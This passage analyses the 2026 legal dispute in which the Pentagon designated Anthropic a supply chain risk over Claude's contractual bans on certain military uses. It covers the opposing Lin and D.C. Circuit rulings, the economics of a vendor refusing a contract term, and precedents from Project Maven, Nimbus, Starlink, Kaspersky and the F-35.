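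Using the act to remove a limit from a software contract would have been new, and no court seems to have decided whether it is possible. Federal regulations let a supplier reject an order under the act if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were regular terms, since every version of its military policy had contained them. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same Claude Gov model it was already using, with only two sentences removed from the contract. The Pentagon would have found it harder to demand a model retrained to remove Claude's built-in refusals, because Anthropic did not sell one.

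### From the ultimatum to the removal orders

Hegseth gave Anthropic two warnings on February 24, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the company missed his Friday deadline, the Pentagon would immediately declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring a supply chain risk implies that Claude endangers military systems, while using the Act implies that it is essential to them. Hegseth did not say at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

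Amodei refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the technology of a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have made Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, choose between the two.

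Many agencies obeyed within hours. An internal message at the State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, ended all use of Claude. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. None of these agencies took part in the argument over autonomous weapons.

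The formal justification came after Hegseth's post. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote his risk memorandum one business day later, and on March 3 Hegseth signed determinations under Section 3252 of Title 10 and Section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

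The removal order that the Pentagon's chief information officer issued later that week also covered defense industry contracts, and required officials to write the prohibition into all current and future ones.

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. It sued in California over the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the only court Congress allows to review exclusions under that law. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures challenged in the California case while she considered it.

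On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the designation under Section 4713. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the exclusion. For the next several months, the Pentagon could exclude Claude under Section 4713 but not under the other statute.

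### What Judge Lin struck down

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this argument because the two bans had been in force for two years and the record contained no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no on whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

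Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Due process normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government labels a company a security threat and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Officials can skip this in an emergency, but Lin saw none, since the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new Claude model. A hearing would also have given Anthropic a chance to correct Michael's mistaken belief that the company could access deployed models.

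In 2010, Congress wrote what became Section 3252 because it feared that suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into sensitive military systems. Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term is not that kind of threat. She also found serious procedural errors. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that described none.

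Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings was the easiest part of the case, because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it. Hegseth never withdrew the order.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no constitutional power to issue his directive. But Lin ruled that eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully in carrying it out, and that the Pentagon's own removal orders were also unlawful. She did not require anyone to buy Claude and left the agencies free to end their contracts lawfully.

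### What the D.C. Circuit upheld

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had properly used the section to exclude Claude, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic restricts Claude "with noble intentions" but holding that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

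The law normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows an agency head to delay the notice for an urgent national security reason. Anthropic disputed the urgency. The majority thought any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic answered them, and Hegseth rejected its request for reconsideration on June 3. This reasoning makes the duty to give advance notice rather weak, because an official who has already called a decision "final", as Hegseth did on February 27, is unlikely to reverse it three months later.

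The two sides also argued over milder measures. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges in May that a government that distrusts a model can decline to do business with the company, according to Axios. The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had to act quickly. The majority gave a better reason for going further. It said Claude was also inside contractors' products, so Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use by every prime contractor. The majority also said the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

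| Question | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What may that person do? | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the company need a bad motive? | Yes; the statute covers covert, hostile acts | No |
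| Did the Pentagon properly reject milder measures? | No, it never discussed any | Yes, it could choose a clean break |
| Was notice afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

### How both rulings can stand

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software and says openly that the program won't plan a strike within 200 meters of a hospital. The company is not an adversary and has subverted nothing, so Section 3252 does not apply. But it is a "person", and on the majority's reading it has manipulated the product's operation to deny a function the military wants. Section 4713 would therefore let the Pentagon exclude it. The D.C. Circuit could uphold one designation without calling Lin wrong about the other, and it wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under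 the narrower definition.

The statutes' wording does not explain every difference between the rulings, since both require a finding that less intrusive measures "are not reasonably available", and the courts applied those words to much the same record. The majority was right that ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have removed Claude from contractors' software. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules can deal with subcontractors, but the rule she cited covers debarred companies and exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude. Still, a secretary who has to find that no milder measure will work should be able to show that someone considered alternatives, and the Pentagon's record contained no evidence of that.

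The courts also disagreed about motive, and each is more convincing about the measures it reviewed. On February 24, before Amodei publicly refused, Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. That supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract term triggered the exclusion from Pentagon systems. But a dispute over military uses cannot explain why a housing agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for private customers. For those measures, Trump's and Hegseth's insults about the company's politics are better evidence of motive.

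Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies may use Claude again. Contractors may use it in work for other customers, though keeping that work separate could be difficult. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many stop, the exclusion will in practice extend to business that the law doesn't restrict.

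### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Courts often interpret a general word in that position by the words before it, so she took "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

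The text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, which suggests that it knew how to require malice. "Any person" is also broader than the older law's "adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own statements indicate that it had different threats in mind.

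Henderson has the stronger argument about consequences. Under the majority's reading, any developer whose models refuse some requests could pose a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, but that description applies equally to its competitors. The Pentagon would still have to find an exclusion necessary, but the court deferred heavily to Hegseth on that question. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

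The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot also become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a fair reason to replace Claude, but the government could simply buy another product without finding that the company endangers national security.

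### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that other American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

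By November 20 the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and it seems not to have decided by early December. Morse predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stays in force until the court acts. If Anthropic loses there too, it can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The status of Lin's ruling is less clear. The government appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final decision like the one in August. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases, lists the California case as closed on August 27, but that does not rule out an appeal.

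### What a refusal costs the vendor

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. In February the company announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Losing the whole agreement would have cost it less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, which a company with strong views about surveillance could easily afford.

The other measures would have cost far more. Anthropic estimated that if all of them stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss in one year would have been at least ten times the agreement's two-year ceiling. A company that gave the measures a one-in-ten chance of surviving in court would still face an expected loss of at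 least $200 million, equal to that ceiling.

These figures come from Anthropic, which had an incentive to give large ones, but the government did not rebut them. Some customers had reacted before Lin's March order. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no role in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

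Government lawyers noted that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended most of the measures by then. But the Section 4713 exclusion was still in force, so the growth suggests that the exclusion alone costs Anthropic much less than the full set of measures would have. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can lawfully threaten only this smaller loss when a vendor refuses a contract term, which may be the most useful part of the rulings for the next vendor.

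That loss could still ruin a smaller company. A start-up that earns 80 percent of its revenue from defense work could not survive years of litigation, even if it was likely to win. It would probably accept the government's term, and the public would never hear that it had objected.

### How competitors change the bargain

A refusal costs the Pentagon the difference in value between the model it loses and the best available replacement, plus the cost of switching. Suppose Claude is worth $500 million a year to the Pentagon, the best model from a willing rival is worth $450 million a year, and switching costs $100 million once. Anthropic stands to lose $100 million a year in sales.

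| Willing rivals | First-year cost to the Pentagon | Later yearly cost to the Pentagon | Does the refusal prevent the disputed use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $500 million | Yes, unless the Pentagon compels the sale or builds its own model |
| One | $150 million | $50 million | No, but the Pentagon now depends on the rival |
| Several | $150 million or less | $50 million or less | No, and the Pentagon can play the rivals off against one another |

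Anthropic's direct loss is the same in every row, but its bargaining power depends on whether a rival will accept the Pentagon's terms. If no rival will, the Pentagon would lose five times as much as Anthropic each year and would have good reason to accept the two bans. If one does, the Pentagon loses only half as much as Anthropic after the first year.

Competition also changes which threat is believable. If no other model can do the job, excluding the vendor mostly hurts the Pentagon, so compulsion under the Defense Production Act is the more serious danger. If several can, the government has little reason to force an unwilling company to sell, but it can exclude one as a warning to the others and lose little. Hegseth threatened both on February 24, and OpenAI's agreement three days later made exclusion much easier to carry out.

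The government behaved differently once Anthropic had a model it wanted. After the company announced Mythos in April, Amodei met senior White House officials, and they discussed working together. News reports cited by Lin said that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model, and that NASA, like the NSA, had begun deploying it. This happened less than two months after Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again.

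Vendors could restore their bargaining power by refusing together, as the OpenAI and Google employees who signed the February open letter wanted. Antitrust law makes this risky, because competitors who agree to sell only on common terms may be organizing an illegal boycott. Each company can safely decide only for itself, without knowing whether the others will refuse or take the contract.

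## What earlier disputes in cloud, cybersecurity and weapons show

In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to continue military work that other companies were willing to do. It had signed a contract in September 2017 that let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyze drone footage for Project Maven, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google did the work through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) reported that it used this arrangement to conceal the deal. Executives played the contract down as worth only $9 million, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

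About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest in April 2018 (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google did not need a use clause or proof of a breach, since any vendor can decline to renew.

The Pentagon continued the program after losing a supplier. Palantir had taken up the work by December 2019, according to a Business Insider report relayed by AI News (2019). In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,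 2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited the system with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran war, or about 340 a day.

The employees who demanded Google's exit did not have to build the system, and they won a public company pledge against weapons work that lasted until 2025. But the exit did not limit what the Pentagon did with AI, and Palantir's system is much more closely involved in killing than the one Google's employees refused to build. More companies would also be willing to replace an AI company that left today. By May 2026, according to Nolan, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and xAI had accepted terms like Google's, though few of them make a model that could replace Claude.

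### Project Nimbus: a promise not to cut off the customer

Israel's government made sure its cloud suppliers could not leave as easily as Google left Maven. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to Israeli agencies, including the military. The Guardian obtained Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and investigated them with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Wire republished the resulting article.

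According to these documents, neither company may restrict how Israel uses its products, even if a use breaks the company's own terms of service. A company that imposed restrictions would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. A ministry analysis states that Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, with an added penalty and only the customer's own law as the limit.

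According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), an internal Google report from early 2021 warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy that Google hired, advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. Google went ahead with its bid for Project Nimbus anyway, having estimated that an Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. Israel could extend the contract up to 23 years, according to a later internal report.

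Google has repeatedly said publicly that Israel must follow Google's acceptable-use policy. The Intercept (2024) found that Nimbus runs under an "adjusted" policy that Google and the Israeli government drafted together. According to Google's own report, any conflict between its terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way "most advantageous to the customer". A vendor's statement that its policy applies to a government may therefore be true but mean little, because the contract can let the government override that policy.

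The contract also requires Google or Amazon to pay Israel a sum in shekels if a foreign court orders the company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell anyone. The sum is based on the dialing code of the court's country, so 1,000 shekels indicates the United States and 3,900 indicates Italy. Israeli officials recognized that their demands might conflict with American law. Google and Amazon deny evading any legal duty, and neither answered when reporters asked whether it had ever made such a payment.

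Israel could get these terms because it set them before choosing its suppliers. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept them. There is no public sign that either company has since tried to restrict Israel's use, so the penalties may have deterred them without being imposed. This suggests that the best time for an AI company to argue about use limits is before it bids, because a government that makes "any lawful use" a condition of bidding doesn't need to threaten suppliers afterwards.

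### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Since Microsoft was not part of Nimbus, the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud on the company's standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff, hired an outside firm and found no evidence of a breach of those terms.

On August 6 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls each day. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) adds that, according to leaked documents, Azure servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military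 data, though some of it may not have belonged to the unit.

Microsoft hired another law firm, Covington & Burling, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's account. Microsoft acted without going to court or proving exactly what the unit had stored. The ministry got a chance to show that its use complied with the terms.

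This is probably the clearest case of a technology company enforcing a use limit against a military. It also shows how late such enforcement can come. The storage had gone on for about three years, and Microsoft's first review missed it. Microsoft had promised customers that it would not read their content, so its investigators looked only at the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources "had information we could not access". Microsoft has never confirmed what the recordings contained.

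The suspension may not have stopped the surveillance either. According to The Decoder, the data appeared to leave the Netherlands after the article came out, and sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move it to Amazon. If the new storage falls under Nimbus, the new supplier has promised not to cut off the unit, which the previous supplier was free to do.

Microsoft lost Israeli defense business over its decision. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Israeli defense units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry planned to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale. The head of Microsoft's Israeli office left after headquarters investigated whether the office had been open about the military's use of its systems.

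In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and closer checks before it signs national security contracts. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. The clearance review matters for AI companies because a cleared engineer who sees a forbidden use on a classified system may have no right to tell anyone at headquarters.

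The comparison with AI is imperfect because a storage company can host files without examining them, but a language model has to process every prompt. A vendor that ran the model itself might have noticed requests to transcribe and search millions of calls. Once a government holds its own copy of the model, the vendor knows even less than Microsoft did, because it has no storage billing records like those that helped Covington's investigators.

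### Starlink: who controls the coverage

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, shows the power a supplier can have over an army during a war. SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022, and Ukrainian troops came to depend on them. That September, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, according to three people cited in a Reuters report published by Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025).

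In Brovko's summary for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, Reuters reported that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, that drones and artillery units lost their connections, and that a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav went wrong. According to the version in Insurance Journal (2025), Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could tell them little. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

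In the better-known episode, over Crimea, Musk refused to extend coverage. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched the service off near the peninsula to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the service had never been active there and that Musk had refused a request to turn it on. Musk had no military contract at the time and was supplying terminals for free (Fortune, 2023), so Ukraine had no clause to enforce.

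The Pentagon announced in June 2023 that it had contracted with Starlink for service in Ukraine, but it kept the terms secret. In September, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that future contracts would have to be more explicit that the military might use what it buys in war. Such terms would make it harder for a supplier to claim surprise at wartime use. But if the supplier cut coverage anyway, the military could claim damages, which would come too late to help it in battle.

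According to Isaacson, the arrangement with the Pentagon also took away Musk's control over coverage for the terminals it included. If so, this was worth more than any promise to keep the service running. Likewise, an AI buyer that fears a shutdown should use its bargaining power to get control of the running system, and settle for a promise only if it can't.

The Pentagon's arguments against Anthropic often seemed to treat Claude like Starlink, which depends on satellites that SpaceX operates continuously. But the Pentagon's copy of Claude ran without Anthropic's involvement. OpenAI's cloud service is more similar to Starlink.

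### Cybersecurity: from a signature to an inspection

Security clauses in Pentagon contracts are a test of how far a buyer can rely on a vendor's word. Clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's addition to the FAR, gave contractors until the end of 2017 to secure any system that holds sensitive but unclassified defense information. They had to meet 110 security requirements from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the clause in their contracts with subcontractors that handle the same kind of information.

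At first, contractors attested that they met the requirements simply by signing the contract, and the Pentagon rarely checked. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently use basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

In late 2020 the Pentagon began to require cybersecurity scores from contractors. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, down to a minimum of −203. Most companies still graded themselves, yet 87 percent of the 300 contractors that Merrill Research surveyed in 2022 had scores below 70. In a 2025 survey in the same series, only 1 percent felt fully prepared for an outside assessment. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, paid for both surveys and benefits from alarming results, but companies have little reason to make themselves look worse than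 they are.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC), which it announced in 2019, redesigned in 2021 and began putting into contracts on November 10, 2025. It estimated that the program would cover about 221,000 companies. About 139,000 of them handle only basic contract information and may continue to assess themselves. About 77,000 handle more sensitive information and need a three-year certificate from an accredited outside assessor. A senior official at each of these companies must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

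The Pentagon scheduled the general requirement for outside certificates to start on November 10, 2026, almost nine years after the original deadline, and full use of the program for 2028. Some of the delay was needed to do it properly, because somebody had to write the rules, train the assessors and persuade small manufacturers that they could afford an inspection. But the contractor chooses and pays its assessor, so assessors still have an incentive to be lenient.

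Enforcement has come mainly through the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and normally keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

| Contractor | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (July 2022) | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements |
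| MORSECORP (March 2025) | $4.6 million | Left a false security score in place |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (May 2025) | $8.4 million | Used a noncompliant internal system on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation (September 2025) | $875,000 | Failed to run antivirus tools in a lab and submitted a false score |

MORSECORP gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government sent it a subpoena. The $4.6 million penalty is serious for a firm of its size, but the $8.4 million Raytheon settlement was less than the average hourly revenue of Raytheon's parent company, RTX, in 2024.

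The act could apply to an AI company that lies to a federal agency about its safeguards. It works in cybersecurity because the requirements are specific. For example, an employee can tell whether a lab runs antivirus software. It would be much harder to prove that a vendor had not made "reasonable efforts" to build an accurate model. An agency that wants this kind of enforcement should have the vendor attest to facts that an employee could check, such as which tests it ran on which version of the model, and the results.

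A three-year certificate would make little sense for AI, since a company may replace its model several times in that period. AI also has no equivalent of the 110 requirements. Cybersecurity experts broadly agree that multifactor authentication makes a network safer, but AI researchers don't yet agree on which measures would make a language model safe.

### Kaspersky: how to remove a supplier

The government's removal of Kaspersky Lab products, ordered in 2017, is the obvious precedent for Anthropic's exclusion. Kaspersky is a Moscow company whose antivirus software was popular around the world. On September 13, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find Kaspersky products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and, unless the department told them otherwise, start removing them after 90. The department worried that Russian intelligence could use the software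 to get into federal networks, with or without the company's cooperation.

Kaspersky had a chance to respond before the removal started. It sent the department a long rebuttal in November, which the department rejected in December. Congress then passed a statute banning the company's products from October 2018, and a new FAR clause extended the ban to what contractors supply to the government or use to perform its contracts. Kaspersky sued over both the removal order and the statute. In November 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of both suits, reasoning that Congress had acted to protect federal networks and not to punish the company.

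The government never published proof that Kaspersky had spied for Russia, and the court did not require any. The technical risk was plain because antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, sends suspicious ones to the vendor for analysis and takes constant updates from the vendor's servers. A Russian law could also require the company to help the security services. The Pentagon's copy of Claude had no such connection to Anthropic, and nobody suggested that Anthropic answered to a foreign government.

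Removal was manageable because Kaspersky was not essential. About 15 percent of the agencies that had reported by November 2017 had found any trace of its software, and competing antivirus products did much the same job. It was harder to find Kaspersky code that other manufacturers had built into equipment such as firewalls. An agency that wants to remove an AI model has the same problem, since a contractor's software may use a model without showing which one. A contract clause requiring contractors to list the models in their products would cost little and save time in an emergency.

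### The F-35 and the software its buyers don't control

More than a dozen countries have bought or ordered the F-35 fighter from Lockheed Martin. They own their aircraft but not the source code, and even the Pentagon did not buy all the technical data it needs to maintain and repair the jet without the manufacturer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in September 2023 that only about 55 percent of the American fleet could perform its missions that March, and named a lack of technical data among the causes. Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called the original approach to the F-35's data a serious mistake.

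The Pentagon has some power over the manufacturer because it can refuse delivery. From July 2023 to July 2024 it refused jets with a new hardware and software upgrade because the upgrade was not ready, and it later withheld about $5 million per aircraft. The power to refuse delivery is also useful to an agency buying AI, because an agency that has agreed to pay only for a version that passes its tests can withhold payment without proving a breach.

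Allies that buy American weapons worry about a different kind of dependence. In March 2025, after President Trump had paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, a spokesman for the German defense company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that an American "kill switch" in the F-35 was more than a rumor. Rasmus Jarlov, a senior lawmaker in Denmark, said he regretted supporting his country's purchase of the jet. The F-35 program office replied, "There is no kill switch." Switzerland's defense ministry denied that anyone could block its jets from outside, and the head of Belgium's armed forces, Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 is not a remote-controlled aircraft.

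These denials are believable. An enemy that discovered a hidden shutdown command could use it against the jets, and there is no public evidence that one exists. But Washington does not need a switch, because it can withhold spare parts, software upgrades and the mission data files that help the jet recognize enemy radars. After a break with the United States, an ally could keep flying its F-35s for a while, but it would have fewer working jets each month and older information about threats.

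Israel anticipated this and negotiated the right to install some of its own systems on its F-35s and do its own heavy maintenance. Other buyers have fewer options. Gijs Tuinman, a Dutch defense official, suggested in February 2026 that a country could "jailbreak" the F-35 like an iPhone, but a country that did so would still need parts.

A government that has an AI model's weights is better placed than an F-35 owner, because weights do not wear out and a skilled team can adapt them. AI models are also easier to replace. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, while an air force keeps a fighter for decades. In both cases, the buyer has to secure rights to the weights or technical data before it depends on the product. By the time the Pentagon understood how much it needed the F-35's data, Lockheed had little reason to sell it cheaply.

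### Checking what a customer does with exported weapons

An AI company that limits how a government may use its product needs a way to check that the government complies. Arms exporters have tried to do this for decades. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a foreign government that buys American weapons promises to use them only for purposes such as self-defense and internal security, not to pass them on without permission, and to let American officials inspect them. The Pentagon monitors government-to-government sales through its Golden Sentry program.

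Inspectors mostly count items, and for sensitive ones such as night-vision goggles and shoulder-fired missiles, they check serial numbers against a list. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that officials had fallen behind on the required inventories in Ukraine for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely tracked equipment, or 59 percent. The inspector general cited a shortage of staff and the difficulty of moving around a war zone, but did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

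Counting weapons also can't show how a customer uses them. In November 2022 the GAO examined a case from Guatemala, where officials in 2018 had sent Jeeps donated by the Pentagon past the American embassy and the offices of a United Nations-backed anticorruption commission, in an apparent attempt at intimidation. The GAO found that the Pentagon's monitoring program, Golden Sentry, was not designed to verify that recipients use equipment for its intended purpose.

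A supplier that knows about misuse may still not enforce its terms. In May 2024 the Biden administration told Congress it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with international humanitarian law. It still accepted Israel's assurances, and most shipments continued. The United States has far more power over the governments that buy its weapons than any AI company has over the Pentagon. If the United States hesitates to enforce its terms, a company that depends on the Pentagon for revenue and security clearances will probably hesitate more.

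The use of AI can be easier to monitor than the use of weapons, because a system built around a language model can log every request, while a rifle keeps no record of whom it was aimed at. These logs are useful only if the customer lets someone outside the chain of command read them.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

None of the products in these disputes could distinguish an acceptable use from a prohibited one. An Azure server stores a recording of a phone call the same way it stores a payroll file, and a Jeep goes wherever its driver steers it. A language model can refuse a request, even on a classified network, so an AI company can enforce a limit without watching the customer, which Microsoft and the arms inspectors could never do. The model's ability to refuse also gives the customer a reason to be suspicious, which Azure's customers did not have.

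Misuse of an AI model is also harder to define than most of the breaches in these cases. It is clear what counts as a missing missile, and a security score is simple arithmetic, but two lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether ten thousand database queries amount to mass surveillance. Better monitoring would not settle that disagreement, so a contract that relies on logs also needs a definition of misuse precise enough to check the logs against.

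| Case | Clause | Who enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | The vendor's freedom not to renew | Google, under pressure from its employees | Palantir took over, and the program grew |
| Project Nimbus | A reported ban on restricting or suspending the customer's use | Israel, by threat of penalties | No known attempt by Google or Amazon to restrict use |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | A ban on mass surveillance in the standard terms | Microsoft, after a newspaper investigation | Microsoft disabled some services; the unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon |
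| Starlink in Ukraine | No US military contract in 2022; secret terms from 2023 | Nobody in 2022 | A reported outage during an offensive, then a Pentagon contract |
| Defense cybersecurity | Self-attestation, then outside certification | Whistleblowers and the Justice Department | Widespread noncompliance; settlements of $875,000 to $9 million |
| Kaspersky | A federal order, then a statute and a FAR clause | Homeland Security, Congress and contracting officers | Agencies removed the software, and the company lost in court |
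| F-35 | Limited government rights to technical data | Lockheed Martin, by keeping the data | Lasting dependence on the manufacturer |
| Exported arms | The buyer's promises on use, transfer and inspection | The Pentagon and the State Department | Incomplete inventories and little checking of use |

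## Contract terms compared with statutes

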